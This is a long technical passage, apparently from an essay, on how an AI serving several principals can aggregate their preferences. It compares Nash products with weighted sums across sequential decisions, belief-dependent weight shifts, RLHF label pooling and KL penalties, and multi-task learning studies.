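The ex ante product is the easier one to maximize in a Markov decision process. A policy, a rule for what the AI does in every situation, determines how often the AI can be expected to take each action in each state. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, and each principal's expected reward is a linear function of them. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the expected rewards is therefore a convex optimization problem, so the AI can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Fan and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for finding the optimal policy, which may randomize.

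However, the usual planning method, which works backward from the end and scores each action separately, fails under the product. A unit of utility for Alice counts for less the more she expects to receive overall, so the AI can't score an action until it knows the rest of the policy.

The ex post product is much harder to maximize. Fan and colleagues prove that, even when nothing is random, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy, assuming that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. In their proof, items arrive one at a time, the AI gives each to one user, and each user's rewards add up. Maximizing the product then means finding the best way to divide indivisible items, which earlier work had shown to be hard. With an ex ante objective, the AI could split the chance of getting each item among the users, which would remove the difficulty.

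For items whose values add up, *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) presents an efficient randomized algorithm that guarantees slightly more than 69 percent of the highest geometric mean. If items can be worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard, as Bebchuk (2025) proves in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*.

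In sequential problems, an ex post objective also requires memory. Fan and colleagues describe a process in which chance gives one of $n$ users a reward of 1, and the AI later chooses one user to leave out while everyone else gets 1. If the AI remembers who was lucky, it leaves that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it considers only the current state, it leaves out the lucky user with probability $1/n$, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing. With ten users, the expected geometric mean is 1 with memory and 0.1 without.

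*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) makes planning possible again by adding the time and the rewards collected so far to the state. For smooth aggregators and a fixed number of principals, its algorithm comes provably close to the optimum in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. The number of principals is the main obstacle. An AI that distinguishes 100 levels of reward for each principal has to consider 10,000 combinations for two principals and 10 billion for five.

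### After the coin lands

The ex ante product is easier to optimize but harder to carry out. Suppose the AI tosses a coin for the hat and Alice wins. If the AI then recalculates, giving her the hat scores 0 and tossing again scores 1/4, so it tosses again. The same thing happens after every toss, and nobody ever gets the hat. This would continue even if each toss wore away 1 percent of the hat, because giving both people a chance at a damaged hat still yields a positive product.

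The AI can avoid this by evaluating whole policies from the start. A second toss after Alice wins looks attractive only if the AI ignores the chance Bob already had. Tossing once and giving the winner the hat has a product of 1/4, and tossing again whenever Alice wins lowers it to 3/16.

The AI can also use the Nash product once, to choose a policy, and a weighted sum afterward. The policy with the highest product also maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is $w_i/g_i$. If the AI keeps these weights fixed, later events give it no reason to depart from the policy. In the hat example, the two weights are equal, so giving the hat to Alice scores the same as giving it to Bob. The AI then has no reason to repeat the toss, but it needs a record of the result to know who won.

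Critch assumes this kind of commitment when he lets a machine mix policies. Before it receives any input, the machine stores a random number that affects nothing else, uses it to select one policy, and never switches. In practice, the number would have to survive restarts and updates, and both principals would need a way to check that the draw was fair. The loser must also be unable to have the AI rebuilt, since a new AI with no record of the draw would draw again. The principals must also agree on when the policy starts. If Bob lost a similar draw last week, he would want to count from then, while Alice would want to count from today.

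The AI can make its random choice in stages instead of all at the beginning. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) considers a language model that writes a statement on behalf of several people. The method finds the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product of expected utilities, then uses conditional probabilities to carry it out one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the lottery gives "Build the park" a probability of 0.2, "Build the pool" 0.3 and "Fund the library" 0.5. The model starts with "Build" half the time, and when it does, it continues with "the park" 40 percent of the time. Each complete statement therefore appears with its planned probability.

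An ex post objective doesn't need this commitment. Kim and colleagues show that maximizing it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward once the state includes past rewards. The objective satisfies the independence axiom, and the AI has no reason to revise its plan after a toss. But it doesn't satisfy Harsanyi's indifference premise, since the AI can reject a toss that everyone prefers.

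### Separate decisions or the whole policy

The objective must also specify how many decisions the AI considers together. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no questions, Alice values winning the first at 9 and the second at 1, and Bob the reverse. Suppose an AI applies the equal-weight Nash product to each question separately. If Alice wins the first question with probability $p$, the product is $9p\cdot(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$. The second question gives the same result. So the AI tosses a fair coin for each question, and Alice and Bob each expect $\tfrac12\cdot 9+\tfrac12\cdot 1=5$. A quarter of the time, each wins only the question they care less about, and both get 1.

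If the AI considers both questions together, the Nash product is highest when each person wins the question that matters more to them, which gives (9, 9). An AI that maximizes the unweighted sum reaches the same result one question at a time. The Nash product ignores the units of utility, so an AI that maximizes it on a single question treats the difference between 9 and 1 as a difference in units.

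Considering decisions separately can also prevent any deal. Suppose one proposal would raise Alice's utility by 9 and lower Bob's by 1, and another would do the reverse. If the AI may not leave anyone below the status quo on any decision, it rejects both, even though together they would raise each person's utility by 8.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem for the Nash approach that its recommendations can depend on whether decisions are taken separately or together. In their example, Jenny is equally confident in two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. One theory gives most weight to extinction risk and the other to not killing. If she applies the Nash product to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for both. If she considers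 them together, she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10.

Nobody can consider every future decision at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no privileged way to divide decisions into smaller groups. They therefore want a rule whose recommendations stay roughly the same under many groupings. A weighted sum meets this requirement if the questions are separable under each theory, but the Nash product does not. They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse overall than at least one version of the weighted sum, though they don't find the comparison clear-cut.

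An AI that keeps a running account of what each person has received does only somewhat better than one that tosses a coin for each question separately. Suppose it decides the first question with a fair toss, then maximizes the product of Alice's and Bob's total gains. If Alice won the first question, it gives Bob the second, and they reach (9, 9). If Bob won, Alice has 0 and Bob has 1, and the best lottery gives her the second question with probability 5/9. On average, Alice gets about 4.8 and Bob gets 7. Their total of about 11.8 is higher than the 10 from separate tosses but well below 18, because the AI settled the first question without considering the second.

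A better solution uses the fixed weights from the overall plan. At (9, 9), both principals' weights are $\tfrac12/9$, so the AI can decide each question by an equal-weight sum and still reach the outcome with the highest Nash product. To do this, the AI must forecast the decisions to come. If the second question never arises, Bob has given up the first and received nothing in return, whereas a separate toss would have given him a chance of winning it. The method also leaves ties on a flat frontier, where the AI would again need a record of how it broke them.

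Whether an AI chooses one decision at a time or a whole policy matters less when it makes many similar decisions. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies the agents' expected rewards under a lottery over the options in a single round. If an AI tosses a fair coin for a new hat on each of 100 days, Alice will probably receive 40 to 60 of the hats. An AI that planned the whole sequence ex post would give her exactly 50.

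### Beliefs that change the weights

Now suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the odds. The AI will divide 100 dollars between them after seeing whether it rains, and Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 while Bob thinks it is 0.4. Each judges the AI's policy by their own beliefs, so an efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility under her probabilities and Bob's under his.

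Each expectation adds up what happens after every possible observation, multiplied by its probability. The AI can therefore decide separately what to do after each observation $o$, by maximizing

$$w_A P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A\mid o]+w_B P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[u_B\mid o].$$

Critch's theorem extends this to long sequences of observations and actions. At every step, an efficient AI multiplies each principal's original weight by the probability that principal assigned to everything the AI has observed, given its actions. If the principals have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the relative weights don't change.

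If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3. On the flat frontier for money, Alice gets all 100 dollars if it rains and Bob gets all of it if it doesn't. Critch and Russell show the same effect with their cake, when Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Giving the whole cake to whoever is right has an expected utility of 27 for each of them, compared with 20 from sharing it. An AI with fixed weights can't do this, because it would ignore the color.

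### Would the principals accept this in advance?

Alice expects 80 dollars from the bet on rain and Bob expects 60, so both prefer it to an even split. They don't have to negotiate the weights precisely, because the AI makes the same bet whenever Alice's initial weight is between 1/3 and 3/4. When we measure each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, their disagreement puts a kink in the straight frontier at (80, 60). The weighted sum now selects a compromise in expectation, but one of the two people is certain to end up with nothing.

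*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes the shifting weights as bets in which the principals stake their influence over the AI, and suggests replacing the weighted sum with a bargaining objective. If the AI applies the equal-weight Nash product to whole policies, it makes the same bet, because the bet's product is $80\times 60=4{,}800$, while an even split's is 2,500. The bet is smaller if the AI shifts the weights and then applies the product after seeing the weather.

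| Rule | Alice–Bob if it rains | Alice–Bob if it stays dry | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shifted weights, sum | 100–0 | 0–100 | 80 | 60 |
| Shifted weights, product after the weather | 67–33 | 25–75 | 58 | 58 |

The smaller bet is inefficient by their own estimates, but it always leaves both of them with something. Maximizing a weighted sum with shifted weights would divide the money the same way if both had logarithmic utility.

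Small differences in accuracy build up as the AI makes many observations. Suppose Alice gives a daily event a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.5, and it happens on 60 percent of days. If their weights start equal, they are about 7.5 to 1 in Alice's favor after 100 days and more than 500 million to 1 after 1,000 days. The event needn't have anything to do with what either of them wants. Bob would lose nearly all his influence because his forecasts were slightly worse, even if his interests mattered as much as before.

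A cautious principal would also wonder why the other party is so willing to bet. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and don't want to change their own after taking the disagreement into account. Many real disagreements would shrink if each side considered the other's beliefs in this way. The principals may also misreport what they believe. If both have logarithmic utility in the rain example and Bob is honest, Alice does better by reporting a probability of rain of about 0.69 than her true 0.8, because she gives up less if it stays dry.

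Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled, so even honest principals have to keep the agreement after they lose. This is easy when the bet is about the color of a cake. It is harder for two nations that share an AI to avoid an arms race, because the nation whose weight has almost vanished gains little by staying and may still be able to build its own AI. The nations could limit how far the weights may shift, or keep observations that are irrelevant to the AI's work from affecting them. Each nation's expected utility at the start would be somewhat lower, but the loser would have more reason to stay.

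## What happens when AI systems are trained on these objectives

Developers who train a language model for many users rarely choose an aggregator. They usually rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labelers compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward model to the pooled comparisons. This model scores answers so that the difference in scores predicts which of two answers a labeler would pick, and the language model then learns to give answers with high scores. Nobody has to decide how much Alice's wishes count against Bob's, but the fitting procedure still determines how the model treats their disagreements.

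### What pooled labels optimize

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Alice supplies 55 percent of the labels and always picks the first answer, while Bob supplies 45 percent and always picks the second. If the fitted model gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the fitting procedure maximizes

$$0.55\log p + 0.45\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.55$. This is a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of probabilities instead of utilities. An AI that applied the Nash product to the single hat would maximize the same expression, with $p$ as Alice's chance of getting it. In this simple case, the developer has used the Nash product without meaning to.

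Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general result, again assuming linear utilities. They also assume that a person picks an answer worth $d$ more to them than the other with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A model trained on pooled labels then gives each person the same expected welfare as they would get from a procedure that draws a labeler at random for each query and follows that labeler's choice. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training. The equivalence holds for each person's average over all queries, so the model can still differ from the procedure on a particular query.

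Under the same assumptions, maximizing the weighted sum of utilities instead leads to a vertex (an extreme point) of the feasible set, unless the weighted preferences exactly balance on some query. At a vertex, the model gives one answer to each query with certainty. This needn't be anyone's dictatorship point, since the model may give Alice's preferred answer to some queries and Bob's to others. A real model can only approach a vertex, because its parameters would have to grow without limit to remove all randomness.

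Pooling labels can leave both people worse off than maximizing the sum would, as in the earlier example with two yes-or-no questions, worth 9 and 1 to Alice and 1 and 9 to Bob. If they supply equally many labels and always label according to their preferences, the pooled model gives each answer with probability one half. Each person then expects a utility of 5, whereas maximizing the sum would give each of them 9. The labels record which answers Alice and Bob prefer, but not how much they care about each question.

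Inconsistent labels provide some of the missing information about how strongly each person prefers an answer. According to the formula, someone who values an answer by 1 more than the alternative picks it 73 percent of the time, and someone who values it by 9 more almost always picks it. When the pooled model is trained on labels like these, each person gets their preferred answer to the question that matters more to them 63 percent of the time, and each has an expected utility of about 6.1.

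But this also rewards exaggeration. If Bob labels the first question as though he cared about it a lot, Alice's chance of winning it falls from 63 to 50 percent. He gains 0.13 units of utility and she loses 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, everyone has an incentive to exaggerate if each person supplies the same share of the labels on every query. The incentive disappears when labelers always pick the answer they prefer, because they can't appear any more decisive.

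Each person's share of the labels acts as their weight, so the developer sets the weights by choosing whom to hire and how much each person labels. A developer who knows who supplied each label can also count some people's labels more heavily on particular queries. With the right adjustments, the model can learn the average preferences behind any weighted sum, but the developer must know how strongly people feel to find them.

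### How a penalty for change softens a corner

In the second stage of RLHF, the developer usually subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the language model as it was before this stage. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $p(y)$ its probability under the new model and $p_0(y)$ its probability under the reference model, training maximizes

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

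The second sum measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, $p(y)$ is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$.

Now suppose the developer knows Alice's and Bob's utilities and uses their weighted sum as the score, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Each answer is worth 1 to the person who prefers it and 0 to the other, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.45. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the new model gives Alice's answer with probability

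$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1/b}}.$$

If the scores come from pooled labels, as in the first example, Alice's answer scores $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, more than Bob's.

| Penalty strength $b$ | Alice's answer, weighted sum of utilities | Alice's answer, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model matches the labelers' shares only at $b = 1$. As the penalty weakens, the model favors the majority more, and with almost no penalty it gives the majority's answer nearly every time. The random-labeler result therefore describes a model that gives each answer with its fitted probability, and further training to raise the score can remove this mix of answers.

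Some developers use very weak penalties. Zhu and colleagues set the strength to 0.001, with rewards that range from 0 to 1. If training reached the optimum at that strength, the model would almost never give Bob's answer if it scored 0.1 lower than Alice's. Even if Alice's answer scored only 0.001 higher, the model would give it 73 percent of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model's randomness as a form of compromise between people who disagree. With only these two answers, this is correct in terms of expected utility. At $b = 0.1$, Alice expects 0.73 and Bob 0.27, so both gain and neither gets their dictatorship point. If they ask many similar questions, Bob will get his answer about a quarter of the time, but if the model makes only one important decision, one of them gets nothing. If the operator has the model always give its most probable answer, Alice always gets hers.

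Strengthening the penalty brings Alice's and Bob's chances closer together, but it can also make the model give more answers that help neither of them. Suppose there is a third answer that is worth nothing to either person, and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. When the score is the weighted sum, the trained model gives the useless answer 0.3 percent of the time at $b = 0.1$ and 23 percent of the time at $b = 1$.

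The mixture also depends on the reference model. If that model gave Alice's answer 10 percent of the time and Bob's 90 percent, the new model would give Alice's answer 23 percent of the time at $b = 0.1$, although she has the larger weight. The penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model, whether or not the reference model was fair to Alice and Bob.

Pooled labels can even hide a good compromise. Suppose a third answer is worth 0.7 to both people, and they supply equally many labels without mistakes. Alice and Bob each prefer their own answer to the compromise, and the compromise to the other person's answer. Every answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, and all three get the same score. If the reference model favors none of them, the trained model gives all three equally often at any penalty strength. Alice and Bob then each have an expected utility of about 0.57. Maximizing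 the sum of their utilities would select the compromise and give each of them 0.7.

### Who loses in data on human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied several objectives to four sets of real human choices. In three, people chose between patients who needed a kidney, between recipients of donated food, or between groups of characters in trolley problems. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators each made at least 20 comparisons of language-model answers. The researchers fitted a utility function to each person's choices, then calculated how much each person would gain or lose under each objective compared with a random choice between the two options.

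One study compared maximizing the equal-weight sum, training on pooled labels, following the preferences of one person drawn at random (random dictatorship), and maximizing the sum with a floor on each person's utility. For language-model answers, each of the first three left some annotators worse off than picking an answer at random would. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, and raising it toward zero removed the harm. The floor lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of annotators whose floors were hard to meet. Everyone else would benefit if one of them were removed from the dataset.

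Random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly across people when choices were nearly deterministic, but its average welfare was substantially below the highest achievable.

| Choices between | Average gap between majority and minority shares | Average welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
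| Groups in trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The gap ranges from 0, when every choice splits people evenly, to 1, when everyone agrees on every choice. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, for instance when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. These datasets contain no pattern that extreme.

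The figures depend on how well the fitted utilities describe people's preferences. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 74.5 percent of the choices set aside for testing between language-model answers, but only 60.1 percent of those in trolley problems, where guessing would get half right. Some of the calculated harm may therefore reflect errors in the estimates. Adding squared terms, which let a feature have diminishing value, improved both measures of prediction only for choices about kidney patients, where it hardly changed the results.

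The utilities may also not be comparable between people, because this kind of model assigns larger utility differences to a person who chooses consistently than to one who chooses erratically. An equal-weight sum then gives the consistent person more influence, even if both care equally about the outcome. The objectives did not include the Nash product, and the researchers did not train a language model on any of them.

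### Training a model on a product

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fitted separate reward models to groups with different preferences and trained a language model to maximize the reward of the worst-served group. They reported that this raised the win rate for minority groups by over 33 percent without hurting the majority. They compared it with ordinary RLHF on a single pooled reward, so the benefit could come from modeling the groups separately, from maximizing the worst-served group's reward, or from both.

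*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies the Nash product, the sum and leximin within one framework. Its theorems cover how much data a learner needs to come close to the optimum for each objective, but they don't show what a language model does after training on that objective.

Zhu and colleagues built the assistant GTAlign by training a language model with three billion parameters through reinforcement learning. The reward was the square root of the product of a user score and a model score. The training tasks were mathematics problems, article writing, ambiguous questions and potentially harmful requests.

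Answer quality makes up half of the user's score, and avoiding long answers and long reasoning makes up the rest. In the model's score, the same answer quality counts for 40 percent, length for 20 percent, and following a prescribed reasoning format and correctly analyzing a table of payoffs for the other 40 percent. The second party therefore represents what the developers want from the model, not the preferences of another human principal.

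The researchers also trained versions on the user's score alone, on the model's score alone and on the equal-weight sum. GTAlign's geometric mean of the two scores was on average 7.2 percent higher than the best of these. That comparison favors GTAlign because it was rewarded for the geometric mean, so the separate scores are more informative.

| Task | User and model scores, trained on the sum | User and model scores, trained on the product | Total, trained on the sum | Total, trained on the product |
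|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 and 0.626 | 0.417 and 0.611 | 0.918 | 1.028 |
| Article writing | 0.397 and 0.780 | 0.465 and 0.753 | 1.177 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 and 0.798 | 0.656 and 0.816 | 1.416 | 1.472 |
| Harmful requests | 0.620 and 0.804 | 0.622 and 0.824 | 1.424 | 1.446 |

The model trained on the product got a higher total on all four tasks than the model trained on the sum, although the second model was rewarded for that total. If training had found the best policy for the sum, no other policy could have got a higher total, except through differences between training and test questions. The product may have been easier to learn from, or one training run may have gone better. Either way, the advantage in this experiment does not come from the sum and the product having different optima.

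Training on the sum also didn't produce a corner solution. Answer quality counts toward both scores, so a better answer helps both parties. The product-trained model beat the sum-trained model on both scores for 488 questions, and the sum-trained model beat it on both for 78. Neither model did better on both scores for the other 586 questions.

Three people rated answers on a scale from 1 to 5, which provides a check that doesn't rely on the formula. GTAlign averaged 4.15, the original model 3.46, and a version trained only to imitate example answers 3.73. The raters didn't score the model trained on the sum, so the ratings don't show whether people prefer answers from a model trained on the product.

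### Choosing whose preferences to learn

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied a sum and a strongly curved aggregator to the same simulated people, each described by a user profile. The researchers could collect true preference labels for 20 percent of the comparisons and had to rely on an AI's predictions for the rest. Each person's utility was the accuracy of the labels that represented them, and the aggregator determined whose true labels they collected.

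The curved aggregator is from the power family with $\alpha = 6$. Compared with the equal-weight sum, it raised the average utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across four collections of profiles.

The small effect is less surprising given how little extra priority the formula gave the worst-served people. In the African collection, before anyone collected labels, utility averaged 0.819 overall and 0.771 in the worst-served tenth. The researchers added 0.5 to every utility before applying the curvature, so an equal improvement in accuracy counted only about 25 percent more for someone in the worst-served tenth than for the average person.

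Curvature made a larger difference when the weights were unequal. With a weighted sum, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the people sent that group over a third of the labels and raised its average utility by 9 to 10 percentage points, which reduced accuracy for the worst-served people. With the same weights and $\alpha = 6$, the favored group gained only about 4 points over the equal-weight sum, and the worst-served tenth did 1.2 to 1.5 points better than under the unequally weighted sum. The curved aggregator still favored the chosen group, but moved fewer labels to it as its members became better off.

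These differences nearly disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained language models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted the preferences of the people whose labels had been used. In the two collections where they varied the settings, each measure of accuracy differed by at most 0.13 percentage points between settings. But they trained every model with the same loss function and changed only which labels were accurate. They also didn't include $\alpha = 1$, the Nash product. So the experiment tests how to allocate labels, but doesn't show what happens when a model's own objective changes from a sum to a product.

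### Weighted sums in multi-task learning

A larger body of evidence on sums and products comes from multi-task learning, where one neural network learns several tasks and each task has a loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the tasks as bargainers. At each training step, its method changes the network in the direction that maximizes the product of the tasks' immediate improvements. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Improvements are measured from the network as it stands before each step, so the method doesn't maximize the product of the tasks' final gains.

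Other researchers found that plain sums work well. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that minimizing the unweighted sum of the losses, with standard techniques to stabilize training, matched or outperformed more complicated methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) also reports that specialized methods did no better than well-tuned conventional training.

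Their results are a good reason not to assume that a sum will fail in practice. But researchers can train with many sets of weights and keep the one whose results they like, whereas Alice and Bob may have to agree on weights before they know the frontier. Tasks can also share useful skills, so improving one improves another, and many common losses are curved.

Suppose a network outputs one number. Alice, whose weight is 0.55, wants it to be 0, and Bob, whose weight is 0.45, wants it to be 1. If each person's loss is the square of the distance from their target, the weighted sum of losses is smallest at 0.45, close to the middle. If the loss is the distance itself, the sum is smallest at 0, Alice's target.
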